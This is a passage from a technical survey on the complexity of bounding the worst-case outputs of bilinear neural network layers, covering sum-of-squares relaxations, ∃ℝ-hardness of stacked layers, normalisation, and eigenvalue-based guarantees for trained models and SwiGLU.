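The hypothesis is related to Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables and matches every value of one with exactly one value of the other. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where one can satisfy almost all the constraints from games where one can satisfy almost none. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture by one of its models. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that the proof comes with a certificate in the proof checker Lean. According to *What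 the Machine Invented* (2026), the formal proof covers the full statement and spans 475 files.

This does not settle the small-set expansion hypothesis. Raghavendra and Steurer proved that their hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture, but Barak and colleagues knew of no reduction in the other direction. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results on theoretical computer science, including the Unique Games proof, but no group's title mentions small-set expansion. *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (2026), from November, still treats the hypothesis as an assumption, so it appears to be open. Barak and colleagues thought the two conjectures were probably equivalent. If they were right, the new proof also makes small-set expansion hardness more likely.

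### An unconditional limit on sum-of-squares relaxations

Harrow, Natarajan and Wu proved a lower bound without unproven assumptions, but it applies only to sum-of-squares relaxations. Hopkins and Tiegel report that approximating the 2→4 norm within any constant factor takes at least log n rounds of the hierarchy, up to a factor polynomial in log log n. Rounds correspond to the levels in the previous section, so no fixed level achieves a constant factor for all layers, and hence neither does any polynomial-size program in this hierarchy.

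Hopkins and Tiegel combine this result with tensor powers to cover larger factors. For large p, approximating the 2→4 norm within a factor of n^(1/p) takes p rounds, up to logarithmic factors in p, so a smaller exponent requires a larger program. A different kind of algorithm might avoid this limit.

### General and random tensors

For general three-way tensors there is evidence of a stronger barrier, near n^(1/4). Tang, Han and Zhang (2026), in *From Reverse Detection–Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation*, derive it from a statistical problem, which is to test from data whether an unknown tensor is zero or has spectral norm at least S. Suppose a fast method can estimate the tensor with an error of norm at most R, where R is much smaller than S. The estimate then has norm at most R if the tensor is zero and at least S − R otherwise, so a fast algorithm that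 approximates the norm within a factor well below S/R would tell the two cases apart. If no fast test can do that, no such algorithm exists.

Tang and colleagues apply this to a model in which the unknown tensor is a cumulant. The entries of a third-order cumulant are the average products of three coordinates of the data, after subtracting each coordinate's mean. For symmetric tensors of order three and size n, the resulting barrier is n^(1/4)/(log n)^13.5. By Banach's theorem, the spectral norm of such a tensor is also the worst-case output norm of a layer with as many outputs as inputs, so the barrier applies to bilinear layers.

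This barrier has two limitations. It depends on a conjecture that no polynomial-time test can detect the signal in this model if low-degree polynomials of the data cannot. Tang and colleagues cite counterexamples to broader versions of the conjecture, so they state it only for their specific model. The logarithmic factor is also so large that, if the unstated constant were 1, the barrier would exceed 1 only for n above about 10¹³⁴.

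The exponent ¼ also appears for random tensors. In an n × n × n tensor with independent standard Gaussian entries, any fixed choice of three unit vectors gives a standard normal number. A grid of directions fine enough to estimate the norm has exponentially many such choices, and the largest of e^(cn) normal numbers is about √(2cn), so the true norm grows like √n. Degree-four sum of squares certifies only a bound of about n^¾, as the previous section reported, which is too high by a factor of about n^(1/4), or 8 at n = 4,096. Ghosh reports that degree q reduces this factor to about (n/q)^(1/4), up to logarithms. Halving the factor therefore requires a degree 16 times as high, and the size of the program is exponential in the degree.

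Even before training, a transformer layer's interaction tensor has much more structure than a random tensor of this kind. With 512 inputs and outputs, an interaction tensor has about 67 million independent entries, but a layer with 2,048 hidden units has only about 3 million weights to determine them. The random case therefore doesn't show how loose the bounds are for a transformer layer.

The barrier near n^(1/4) doesn't apply to quadratic layers with P = I either, since their tensors have a special form. Hopkins and Tiegel's algorithm achieves n^(1/4) for these layers, but the matching exponent is a coincidence. For general tensors, the best guarantee is still √(n/log n), and nobody knows where the true limit lies between the exponents 1/4 and 1/2.

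### Accuracy in exchange for time

Tighter estimates of N are possible when the error is measured relative to the product bound. Barak and colleagues show that a higher-degree sum-of-squares relaxation overestimates N² by at most ε times the square of the product bound. Their method takes h^(O(log h/ε²)) time, which Brandão and Harrow later reduced to h^(O(1/ε²)), a polynomial for any fixed ε. If the product bound is twice N, then ε = 0.1 makes the estimate of N at most 18% too high. Quadratic layers are therefore hard when the product bound is far above N. However, the exponent in this example is proportional to 1/ε² = 100, so the method is only of theoretical interest.

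Algorithms that take more than polynomial time can trade running time for accuracy. Hopkins and Tiegel cite a 2017 method that approximates N for quadratic layers within a factor of about n^((1−α)/2) in roughly exp(n^α) time, for any α between 0 and 1. At α = ½ the factor is n^(1/4), which their own algorithm now achieves in polynomial time. For bilinear layers in general, a result that Ghosh reports on cubic polynomials in k variables gives a factor of √(k/t) in 2^(O(t)) · poly(k) time. Here the polynomial is uᵀf(x), so k is the number of inputs plus the number of outputs.

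For a factor close to 1, Jeronimo and colleagues give an algorithm that takes about exp(√n) time. Let W be the projection onto a subspace of n-dimensional space, which makes it a layer with n inputs and n hidden units. They prove that sum of squares of degree 2k approximates its 2→4 norm within a factor of

1 + O(√n/k + n/k²),

so a degree proportional to √n/ε is enough for a factor of 1 + ε, or about 1 + 2ε for N. They extend the approach to other matrices too.

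Barak and colleagues had earlier shown how to decide, in similar time, whether such a subspace contains a vector as concentrated as one spread evenly over δn coordinates. The √n in the exponent comes from treating large and small values of the subspace's dimension, D, separately. The squared lengths of the rows of W add up to D, so some row has a squared length of at least D/n, and N is at least D/n. If D is at least √(n/δ), this bound is at least 1/√(δn), the output norm of the evenly spread vector, so the answer is yes. If D is smaller, an algorithm can search a grid in D dimensions, which takes time exponential in about √n.

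Jeronimo and colleagues' proof improves on this yes/no test by giving any desired accuracy. But at n = 4,096, even k = √n = 64 would require a Gram matrix with about 10¹⁴² rows, and for that k the theorem guarantees only an approximation within some constant factor.

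## What happens when bilinear layers are stacked?

When one bilinear layer feeds another, a single output becomes as hard to bound exactly as the whole output vector of one layer. Bounding each layer in turn still gives valid upper bounds, but their errors can grow doubly exponentially with depth.

Let the first layer compute y = f(x), with yₖ = xᵀQₖx, and let R be the second layer's interaction matrix for some output direction. The output along that direction is

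g(x) = yᵀRy = Σₖₗ Rₖₗ (xᵀQₖx)(xᵀQₗx).

Each term is a product of two quadratic forms, so g is a quartic, a polynomial whose terms all have degree 4. Every further layer doubles the degree, so L layers give degree 2^L. Doubling the input vector of a three-layer stack therefore multiplies the output by 2⁸ = 256. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) appends a constant 1 to the input, which lets a stack also produce terms of every lower degree. The attention layers of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues raise the degree faster than bilinear layers do. They have degree 5, so one of them followed by a bilinear layer has degree 10.

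With 512 inputs, a polynomial of degree 8 can have about 10¹⁷ coefficients. The number of weights grows only linearly with depth, so the weights still describe the function compactly. But there is no longer a matrix whose eigenvalues give the largest output.

### One output is no longer easy

Take a graph layer from the clique reduction, for which the largest squared output length on unit inputs is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the graph's largest clique. Let the second layer square each of its inputs and add up the squares. The stack then has one output,

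g(x) = ‖f(x)‖²,

and its maximum is 1 − 1/ω. Finding the exact maximum of a single output is therefore NP-hard for two layers.

Each layer looks easy to bound along a single output direction. Each output of the graph layer has an exact bound of 0.707, and the second layer's interaction matrix is the identity, whose eigenvalues are all 1. With this matrix, the second layer computes the squared norm of the first layer's output. It can follow any first layer, so every worst-case norm problem for one layer is also a single-output problem for two layers.

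### As hard as solving polynomial equations

NP-hardness understates the difficulty. The class ∃ℝ (read "exists R") contains the yes/no problems that can be translated in polynomial time into the question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. The terms ∃ℝ-hard and ∃ℝ-complete are defined like NP-hard and NP-complete. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) explain in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* that ∃ℝ contains NP and lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers doubt that ∃ℝ equals NP, but nobody has ruled it out. The obstacle to proving them equal is that a real solution may have no short description. For instance, repeated squaring can produce numbers with exponentially many digits.

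Majumdar (2026), in *Tensor Spectral Threshold is ∃ℝ-Hard*, considers the spectral norm of symmetric tensors with four indices, which correspond to quartics. The paper's theorem is that deciding whether this norm reaches a given threshold is ∃ℝ-hard. The main step starts from the question of whether some unit vector z satisfies zᵀQᵢz = 0 for every matrix in a list Q₁, …, Q_r. It builds the quartic

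p(z) = B‖z‖⁴ − Σᵢ (zᵀQᵢz)², with B = 1 + Σᵢ ‖Qᵢ‖_F².

On unit vectors, p is at most B, with equality exactly when every zᵀQᵢz is zero. The choice of B also keeps p at least 1, so |p| = p. The norm therefore equals B if and only if the equations have a solution.

For example, z₁² − 2z₂² = 0 has the unit solution (√2, 1)/√3. Here B = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and the maximum of p is also 6. The equation z₁² + 2z₂² = 0 gives the same B but has no unit solution. Its left-hand side is at least 1 on unit vectors, so the maximum of p is only 5.

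The quartic p is also one output of a two-layer stack. The first layer computes ‖z‖² and all the zᵀQᵢz, and the second adds up their squares with weights B, −1, …, −1. Deciding whether a single output of two stacked layers reaches a threshold is therefore ∃ℝ-hard. Majumdar does not claim that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete, but this follows from the definition of ∃ℝ, because "some unit vector z has p(z) ≥ B" means that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problem is also in ∃ℝ for deeper stacks, because each intermediate value can be given its own variable.

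To show that the equations zᵀQᵢz = 0 are hard to solve, Majumdar starts from a normal form called bounded quartic equality feasibility, which asks whether a polynomial of degree at most 4 has a zero with every variable between −1 and 1. Majumdar cites earlier work and assumes that this problem is ∃ℝ-hard. The assumption is sound because Schaefer and Štefankovič (2022) report in *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for polynomials that are never negative.

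But the step from the normal form to the matrices Qᵢ has a gap, because equations of the form u = vw mix a linear term with a quadratic one and so can't be written as zᵀQz = 0. One can close the gap by starting from quadratic equations with x in the unit ball, which Schaefer and colleagues also list as ∃ℝ-complete. One then introduces a variable x₀, multiplies every linear term by x₀ and every constant by x₀², and adds the equation ‖x‖² + s² = x₀². All the equations now have the required form. In a nonzero solution x₀ cannot be zero, because x and s would then also be zero, so dividing by x₀ gives a solution in the unit ball. Conversely, a solution in the ball gives a nonzero solution of the new equations, which one can rescale to length 1.

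The key quartic has a consequence for single layers that Majumdar does not draw. It can be rewritten as

p(z) = ‖z‖⁴ + Σᵢ [‖Qᵢ‖_F²‖z‖⁴ − (zᵀQᵢz)²],

and by the identity behind the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each bracket is a sum of squared quadratic forms. Some bilinear layer has exactly these quadratic forms as its outputs, and its squared output norm is p. Deciding whether one layer's worst-case output norm reaches a threshold is therefore already ∃ℝ-hard.

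These results concern exact thresholds, where a tiny difference can change the answer from yes to no. The equations y₁ = ½, y₂ = y₁², …, y₁₀ = y₉² and y₁₀ = 0 have no solution, but the values that satisfy the first ten equations miss the last by only 2⁻⁵¹². For a bound with a tolerance of 1%, the earlier results on approximation matter more.

### Bounding one layer at a time

The simplest upper bound treats the first layer's output as an arbitrary vector of limited length. If N₁ is an upper bound on the first layer's worst-case norm, then ‖y‖ ≤ N₁ for unit inputs, and

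|g(x)| = |yᵀRy| ≤ σ(R) · N₁²,

where σ(R) is the largest absolute eigenvalue of R. For the whole output of L layers, the same argument gives

N_L · N_{L−1}² · N_{L−2}⁴ ⋯ N₁^(2^(L−1)).

This bound can be loose for two reasons. First, later layers magnify errors in the bounds on earlier ones. For the 5-cycle graph layer, the flattening bound on N₁ is 41% too high. When the layer that sums the squares is added, the bound on the stack is 1, which is 100% higher than the true maximum of ½.

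The other reason is that the two layers' worst cases may not be able to occur together. Let the first layer compute (x₁², x₂²) and the second 2y₁y₂. The first layer's norm is 1, at (1, 0) or (0, 1). The second layer's largest eigenvalue is also 1, but its eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2. When the first layer's output points in that direction it is (½, ½), with length only 0.707. The layer-by-layer bound is 1, while the true maximum of 2x₁²x₂² is ½. The quartic as a whole has a certificate of the exact value:

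½‖x‖⁴ − 2x₁²x₂² = ½(x₁² − x₂²)².

Such certificates become impractical even faster for stacks than for single layers. For two layers, the sum-of-squares relaxation is as large as the one for a single layer's norm. For three layers with 512 inputs, it needs a matrix with 2.9 billion rows.

The loss from mismatched worst cases also compounds. For example, a stack might repeat the layer f(x) = (x₁², x₁²)/√2. This layer's norm is exactly 1, attained at (1, 0), but its output always points along (1, 1)/√2, where the next layer produces only half of its maximum. Separately, the last column of the table shows the factor by which the stack's bound grows if each layer's norm bound is 10% too high.

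| Layers | Degree | Layer-by-layer bound | True maximum norm | Bound too high by a factor of | Extra factor from 10% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1/8 | 8 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 1/128 | 128 | 4.18 |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 1/2,147,483,648 | 2.1 billion | 405 |

### Carrying directions from layer to layer

One can recover some of this loss by passing on more than a length. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare deep polynomial networks with a recursion that they take from Dooms and colleagues. It starts from the identity matrix G₀ and computes for each layer

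Gᵢ = ½P[(WGᵢ₋₁Wᵀ) ⊙ (VGᵢ₋₁Vᵀ) + (WGᵢ₋₁Vᵀ) ⊙ (VGᵢ₋₁Wᵀ)]Pᵀ.

The trace of the last matrix is the squared Frobenius norm of the entire stack's tensor, and the square root of its largest eigenvalue is an upper bound on the output norm for unit inputs. For one layer this is the output flattening bound. Each step takes well under a second for a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden units. (Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues leave out the factor ½, which cancels when they compare networks. In a bound for two layers, leaving it out would make the result 2.8 times as large.)

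For the repeated layer in the table, the recursion gives the exact values ½, 1/8 and 1/128, because the matrices Gᵢ encode the direction of each layer's output. But for the quartic 2x₁²x₂² it gives 1.41, which is worse than the layer-by-layer bound of 1. The recursion symmetrises each layer separately. Symmetrising over all four copies of the input would lower the bound to 0.82, but in general that requires writing out the full tensor. The recursive and layer-by-layer bounds both take little compute, so one can calculate both and keep the smaller.

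### Residual connections

In a transformer, each layer's output is normally added to its input, so a block computes x + f(x). Two such blocks produce terms of degrees 1, 2, 3 and 4, and L blocks produce every degree from 1 to 2^L.

For one block, the bound along a single direction u is still exact. The output along u is uᵀx + xᵀQ_u x, and the trust-region formula from the section on other input sets, with g = ½u and ε = r, gives its maximum over inputs of length at most r.

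A second block destroys this guarantee, since for long enough inputs the degree-4 terms outweigh the others and the clique construction still works.

For the whole output of one block, the triangle inequality gives ‖x + f(x)‖ ≤ r + Nr². If N is exact, this bound is at most 41% too high. To see this, take a worst-case input x for f, with ‖x‖ = r and ‖f(x)‖ = Nr². Since f(−x) = f(x), −x is also a worst-case input, and at least one of x and −x makes an angle of at most 90° with f(x). For that input, the block's output has length at least √(r² + N²r⁴), and the bound is at most √2 times this length.

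Over many blocks, the bound follows the rule r → r + Nr². Starting from r = 1, with N = 0.1 at every block, the bound is 1.8 after five blocks, 6.1 after ten, 20 after twelve and 26 million after sixteen. The residual connection contributes most while Nr is small, but the quadratic term eventually becomes larger. A network with one input and f(x) = 0.1x² at every block attains all of these values, so the growth isn't necessarily an artefact of the bound.

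### Normalisation between layers

A normalisation step such as RMSNorm stops the growth by resetting the length. Whatever the earlier layers do, the next layer's input lies on a fixed sphere or ellipsoid, so the eigenvalue bound for that set applies. In the usual transformer design, the normalisation acts only on the copy of the vector that enters the layer, and the layer's output is added to the unnormalised vector. If block i can add a vector of length at most cᵢ, the final length is at most ‖x‖ + c₁ + … + c_L, where x is the input to the first block, so the bound grows by addition instead of repeated squaring.

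The bound still doesn't account for which points on the sphere the earlier layers can reach. With RMSNorm before every copy of the repeated layer in the table, and no residual connections, the bound on each layer's output norm is 2, but the true maximum is 1 for every layer after the first. The bound is therefore too high by a factor of two at those layers, but this factor no longer grows with depth.

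The price is that the network is no longer a polynomial. Suppose RMSNorm with gains of 1 sits between two layers, and y has m entries. The second layer's output is then

m · yᵀRy / ‖y‖²,

a ratio of two quartics in x. Polynomial methods can still bound it, because the ratio is at most t whenever t‖y‖² − m·yᵀRy is non-negative, and that expression is a quartic.

The language models in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* use RMSNorm. Dooms and colleagues instead divide by an average length during training, then merge this fixed number into the weights. This keeps their network polynomial, as their algebraic methods require, but it doesn't normalize the length of each input separately, so the doubly exponential growth remains possible.

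### Stacks that remain tractable

Bounding the worst-case output of a stack is easy in principle when it has few inputs. Schaefer and colleagues note that, for a fixed number of variables, one can decide in polynomial time whether polynomial equations have a solution. The sum-of-squares relaxation is exact for two layers with up to three inputs, by Hilbert's theorem on quartics. With two inputs, it is exact at any depth.

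The problem is also tractable when the first layer's outputs span only k dimensions, however many inputs it has. The stack's output is then a polynomial in k quadratic forms of the input x, so the exact method of Grigoriev and Pasechnik, mentioned earlier for a single layer's norm, applies with ‖x‖² as an extra quadratic function. The method takes polynomial time for any fixed k, although the exponent grows with k. It works because the equations for a critical point become linear in x once the values of the k quadratic functions are fixed, which leaves at most about 2k unknowns.

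For k = 2, a more practical method is to maximize yᵀRy over the polygon that Uhlig's method builds around the outputs of two quadratic forms. The polygon contains every possible y, so this maximum is an upper bound. With at least three inputs, the possible outputs fill a convex region, and the bound approaches the true maximum as the polygon gains sides.

The first layer can also have many outputs if the second reads only a few directions. Suppose R has k nonzero eigenvalues ρⱼ, with unit eigenvectors sⱼ. Then

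g(x) = Σⱼ ρⱼ (xᵀQ_{sⱼ}x)²,

which again involves only k quadratic forms. If k = 1, the largest absolute output is |ρ₁| times the square of the largest absolute eigenvalue of Q_{s₁}, so the exact eigenvalue bound survives. If all the ρⱼ are positive, g is the squared output norm of a layer with k outputs, and a grid of directions can bound it. When the remaining eigenvalues of R are small but not zero, dropping them changes the output by at most the largest dropped magnitude times N₁².

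There is some evidence that training produces stacks with simple structure. Dooms and colleagues trained a three-layer network on photographs of house numbers and found that they could remove about 70% of the dimensions between its layers without losing accuracy. That leaves about 77 of the 256 dimensions, still far too many for an algorithm whose exponent grows with k. They also found that about 90% of the norm of the first two layers' interaction matrices came from products with the constant input, which are linear. If those layers were exactly linear, the stack would reduce to a single bilinear layer, and one eigenvalue calculation would again give an exact bound for each output direction.

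## What do the bounds say about trained networks?

In the trained bilinear layers that researchers have examined, a few eigenvalues are often much larger than the rest, so a few input directions largely determine how large each output can get. But most experiments measure how well those directions predict outputs on data, which doesn't establish a worst-case bound. No published work appears to give the worst-case output norm of a trained bilinear layer or an upper bound on it. The published guarantees cover single outputs or classifications near particular inputs.

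### The eigenvalues of a digit classifier

In the one-layer MNIST classifiers of Pearce and colleagues, each digit's score has its own interaction matrix. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors respond to strokes that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right. Top eigenvectors from different training runs have cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

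Keeping ten eigenvectors per digit cost less than 1% of accuracy, as an earlier section reported. That figure is an average over test images, but the eigenvalues could also give a guarantee for a single image. Let R_c and R_k be the parts of the interaction matrices that truncation drops for digits c and k. For an input x to the layer, truncation changes the lead of c over k by

|xᵀ(R_c − R_k)x| ≤ ‖x‖² · σ(R_c − R_k).

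If the truncated classifier scores its top digit above every other digit by more than this bound, the full classifier must make the same prediction. Pearce and colleagues did not report how many test images meet this condition.

The worst-case input for a digit's score is an eigenvector, and it is usually not an image. Drawn in pixels, the eigenvectors have positive and negative regions, while the pixels of an image can't be negative. This makes the eigenvalue bound somewhat pessimistic. Suppose the interaction matrix in pixel space is λvvᵀ, with λ positive and ‖v‖ = 1. Let v₊ contain the positive entries of v and v₋ the sizes of the negative ones. The largest output over non-negative unit inputs is then

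λ · max(‖v₊‖², ‖v₋‖²).

The two squared lengths add up to 1, so the larger is at least ½, and the eigenvalue bound is at most twice the true maximum.

### Pixels that the data never use

Pearce and colleagues also used eigenvectors to attack the classifiers. Because the eigenvectors of different digits overlap, they computed a mask for each eigenvector whose inner product is 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the other top eigenvectors. This takes only the weights, with no training and no test images. Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than randomly shuffled copies did, and the network mistook more images for a 3.

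In a network trained without added noise, the top eigenvectors put weight on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. Masks confined to edge pixels that fewer than 1% of the images use still fooled this network. Ordinary images rarely use these pixels, so training does little to correct their weights. A worst-case bound includes these weights in full, even though they barely affect results on a test set.

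One compromise is to fit an ellipsoid to the data, with short axes along directions in which the data vary little. The eigenvalue bound is still exact on an ellipsoid, and it is usually much lower than on a ball. But the guarantee no longer covers images that an attacker has altered by drawing on the edge.

### An AND gate in a language model

In the six-layer story-writing model, Pearce and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that they call "not-good". It is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. Its interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Two eigenvalues of nearly equal size and opposite sign are what a product of two features would produce. If a and b are perpendicular unit vectors, then

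2c(aᵀx)(bᵀx) = c(pᵀx)² − c(qᵀx)², with p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2,

so the product has eigenvalues c and −c. The feature behaves roughly like this. An input that carries only sentiment overlaps equally with both eigenvectors, and their contributions cancel. If the input also carries negation, it overlaps more with the positive eigenvector and the feature becomes active.

For layer inputs of length r, the feature's raw activation can take any value from −0.66r² to 0.62r². If the gains of the preceding RMSNorm are all 1, then r² = 512 and the limits are −338 and 317. Random inputs of that length come nowhere near these limits, because the contribution of these two eigenvectors has a standard deviation of only about 1.3. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. For a fixed unit vector w and a random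 unit vector x with 1,024 entries, (wᵀx)² exceeds ½ about 10⁵⁶ times less often than wᵀx does. An eigenvalue solver finds the worst case directly, which random sampling has no realistic chance of doing.

### Why a correlation is not a bound

On text, an approximation of the not-good feature built from its two outlying eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the true activation, or 0.76 when the feature was active. Squaring these correlations shows that the approximation accounts for 44% and 58% of the variance, respectively. Across the features of three language models, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 on inputs where the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, most features had correlations above 0.75.

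None of this limits the error on other inputs. Suppose a layer computes x₁² + 5x₂² and x₂ is zero throughout the data. The approximation x₁² then has a correlation of 1 with the layer's output on the data, but its error at x₂ = 1 is 5.

An approximation can also have a good bound despite a low correlation. Suppose an interaction matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 and 511 eigenvalues of ±0.1, and only the largest is kept. The error is at most 0.1r², a tenth of the largest possible output, because the worst case depends on the size of the largest dropped eigenvalue and not on how many are dropped. But on Gaussian inputs the 511 small terms together vary more than the large one, so the correlation is only 0.40.

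The correlations also depend on the choice of output directions. Pearce and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on the same layer, each for twice as long as the one before. The mean correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoders' reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights did not change, so its worst-case output norm stayed the same.

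### Guarantees near particular inputs

Abad Rocamora and colleagues published the most extensive guarantees for trained bilinear layers (see the section on input sets for their results on small changes to images). Their bounds get looser at higher degree. They proved that a convolutional network of degree 2 classified at least 25.4% of CIFAR10 images correctly under any pixel changes of up to 2/255, and attacks showed that the true figure was at most 27.5%. For a network of degree 4, the two figures were 16.5% and 30.5%.

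Other researchers have started to bound the errors of interpretations, as Pearce and colleagues suggested, but for conventional networks. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. They draw a box around the vectors that a sentence and its paraphrases produce inside a language model, and prove a limit on how far the replacement can deviate from the original anywhere in the box. Most of their results are for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The limits were large in its later layers, and attacks found large errors there too, so loose proofs were not the only reason for the large limits. Using the proof method while retraining one sparse autoencoder lowered its proven error limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active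 features provably stayed in the top 20 for every input in the box.

For bilinear layers this problem is much easier. If a layer and its replacement are both bilinear, with interaction matrices Qₖ and Q′ₖ, their difference is another bilinear layer, with interaction matrices Qₖ − Q′ₖ. The largest error in any single output, over all inputs of length at most r, is therefore exactly

r² · maxₖ σ(Qₖ − Q′ₖ).

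This is the same measure of error that Ladner and Althoff use, but it covers a whole ball of inputs instead of a small box. At GPT-2's width of 768, computing it would mean solving 768 eigenvalue problems of size 768, which would take a few seconds. No one appears to have done this for a trained model. The replacement would have to be bilinear, which ordinary transcoders are not.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a related approach to vision models. Its algorithms search for circuits, small parts of a network that account for some behaviour, and prove that a circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous region of inputs.

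### Proofs built from explanations

A different line of research uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A better explanation should give a higher guaranteed accuracy or a shorter proof.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tests this on 151 tiny transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. The table shows the accuracy that several kinds of proof guarantee, averaged over the models.

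| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the direct path from input to output | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | 2 million | 0.0003% |

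The last two rows use the same explanation but bound the remainder differently. The cruder proof uses only singular values, while the better one bounds the differences between entries in each row, which determine the differences between logits. The same choice would arise in Pearce and colleagues' proposal to bound the leftover weights. For a classifier, bounding the differences between logits should give much more useful guarantees than bounding the length of the whole error vector.

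Gross and colleagues also ran into the problem that makes bounds on stacked layers loose. The matrix that determines attention is very nearly rank one, with a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second of about 13, but it is a product of several matrices. When they approximated each factor separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the proof guaranteed nothing.

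These transformers have no feed-forward layers, so the proofs don't cover bilinear layers. The proofs guarantee an average accuracy over a finite list of inputs, not a worst-case bound over all inputs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) notes that researchers had to write such proofs by hand for each model and task, and outlines how one could build them from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary of features shared by several layers. It handles the feed-forward layers by replacing ReLU(x) with the cruder bound |x|. A bilinear layer wouldn't need that step, since the interaction between any two features can be computed exactly from its weights.

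### What an average over all inputs guarantees

The first section's formula for a layer's mean squared output on Gaussian inputs has a version for two layers, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use to define tensor similarity, a measure of how alike two networks are. For bilinear layers f and f′, the average inner product of their outputs is

⟨f, f′⟩ = Σₖ [2 tr(QₖQ′ₖ) + tr Qₖ · tr Q′ₖ].

This formula is simple because the average of a product of four Gaussian entries reduces to averages over pairs. It doesn't require a search over inputs, which is what makes the maximum hard to compute. Tensor similarity is ⟨f, f′⟩ divided by √(⟨f, f⟩⟨f′, f′⟩). It lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

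A similarity of exactly 1 therefore constrains the outputs for every input, but a similarity just below 1 still allows large differences. For example, a layer with 512 inputs and a single output can have an interaction matrix with 256 eigenvalues of 1 and 256 of −1. Raising one eigenvalue from 1 to 2 doubles the largest possible output, yet the tensor similarity between the old and new layers is 0.9985.

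The average implies a weak worst-case bound. Let s be the root-mean-square length of the difference between two layers' outputs. By the formula, s² is at least twice the squared Frobenius norm of the difference between their interaction tensors, so the outputs differ by at most r²s/√2 on any input of length r. For 512 inputs and r = √512, a typical length for a Gaussian input, the bound is 362s. It can't be improved much, because a difference with a single nonzero eigenvalue reaches 296s.

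Unlike real inputs, Gaussian inputs are also spread evenly across all directions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much this matters by training small bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers. For eight of nine input distributions, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' outputs. In the ninth, the last number was always −10, so many of the weights had no effect on the answer, and the correlation fell to 0.61.

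Counting all directions equally can also help, as it did with the hidden trigger described in the first section. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues scored how sharply each measure separated versions of the network from before and after the attack. Comparing outputs on clean images scored 0.09, while tensor similarity scored 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for "9", the attacked class. Comparing outputs on stamped images, which requires knowing the trigger, scored 0.62. An eigenvector of the change in the interaction matrix for the "9" output would show where the two versions differ most and might resemble the trigger, but they do not report trying this.

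### Do the bounds carry over to SwiGLU?

Swish(z) is z times sigmoid(z), so the output of a SwiGLU layer along a direction u is

y(x) = Σₐ gₐ(x) · cₐ(wₐᵀx)(vₐᵀx), with gₐ(x) = sigmoid(wₐᵀx).

A SwiGLU layer computes the bilinear layer's sum with a gate between 0 and 1 on each term. Guy Dar argues in *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."* that directions with a large bilinear output remain important in the SwiGLU layer with the same weights. Define the strength of a direction as the output divided by the squared length of the input. As an input x grows longer, the gate on term a tends to 1 if wₐᵀx is positive and to 0 if it is negative. The opposite happens for −x, so in the limit x keeps some of the terms and −x keeps the rest. Their strengths therefore add up to the bilinear strength, and at least one of them is half of it or more.

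Dar regards the need for arbitrarily long inputs as a weakness, since most models restrict the length. In fact, the argument works at every length. Because sigmoid(z) + sigmoid(−z) = 1, the gates for x and −x always add up to 1, and

y(x) + y(−x) = xᵀQ_u x

exactly. The same identity holds for the whole output vector. If N is the worst-case norm of the bilinear layer, the SwiGLU layer must therefore produce an output of length at least ½Nr² on some input of length r. For very short inputs all the gates are close to ½, so the factor of ½ can't be improved.

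There is no similar limit in the other direction. Dar notes that the argument doesn't exclude stronger SwiGLU directions, and they can be stronger by any factor. Take two hidden units with the same v and c = 1, one with w and the other with −w. In a bilinear layer they cancel completely, so Q_u is zero. In a SwiGLU layer the gates differ, and the sum is

tanh(wᵀx/2) · (wᵀx)(vᵀx),

which approaches |wᵀx|(vᵀx) for long inputs. An upper bound for SwiGLU therefore can't rely on cancellation between units.

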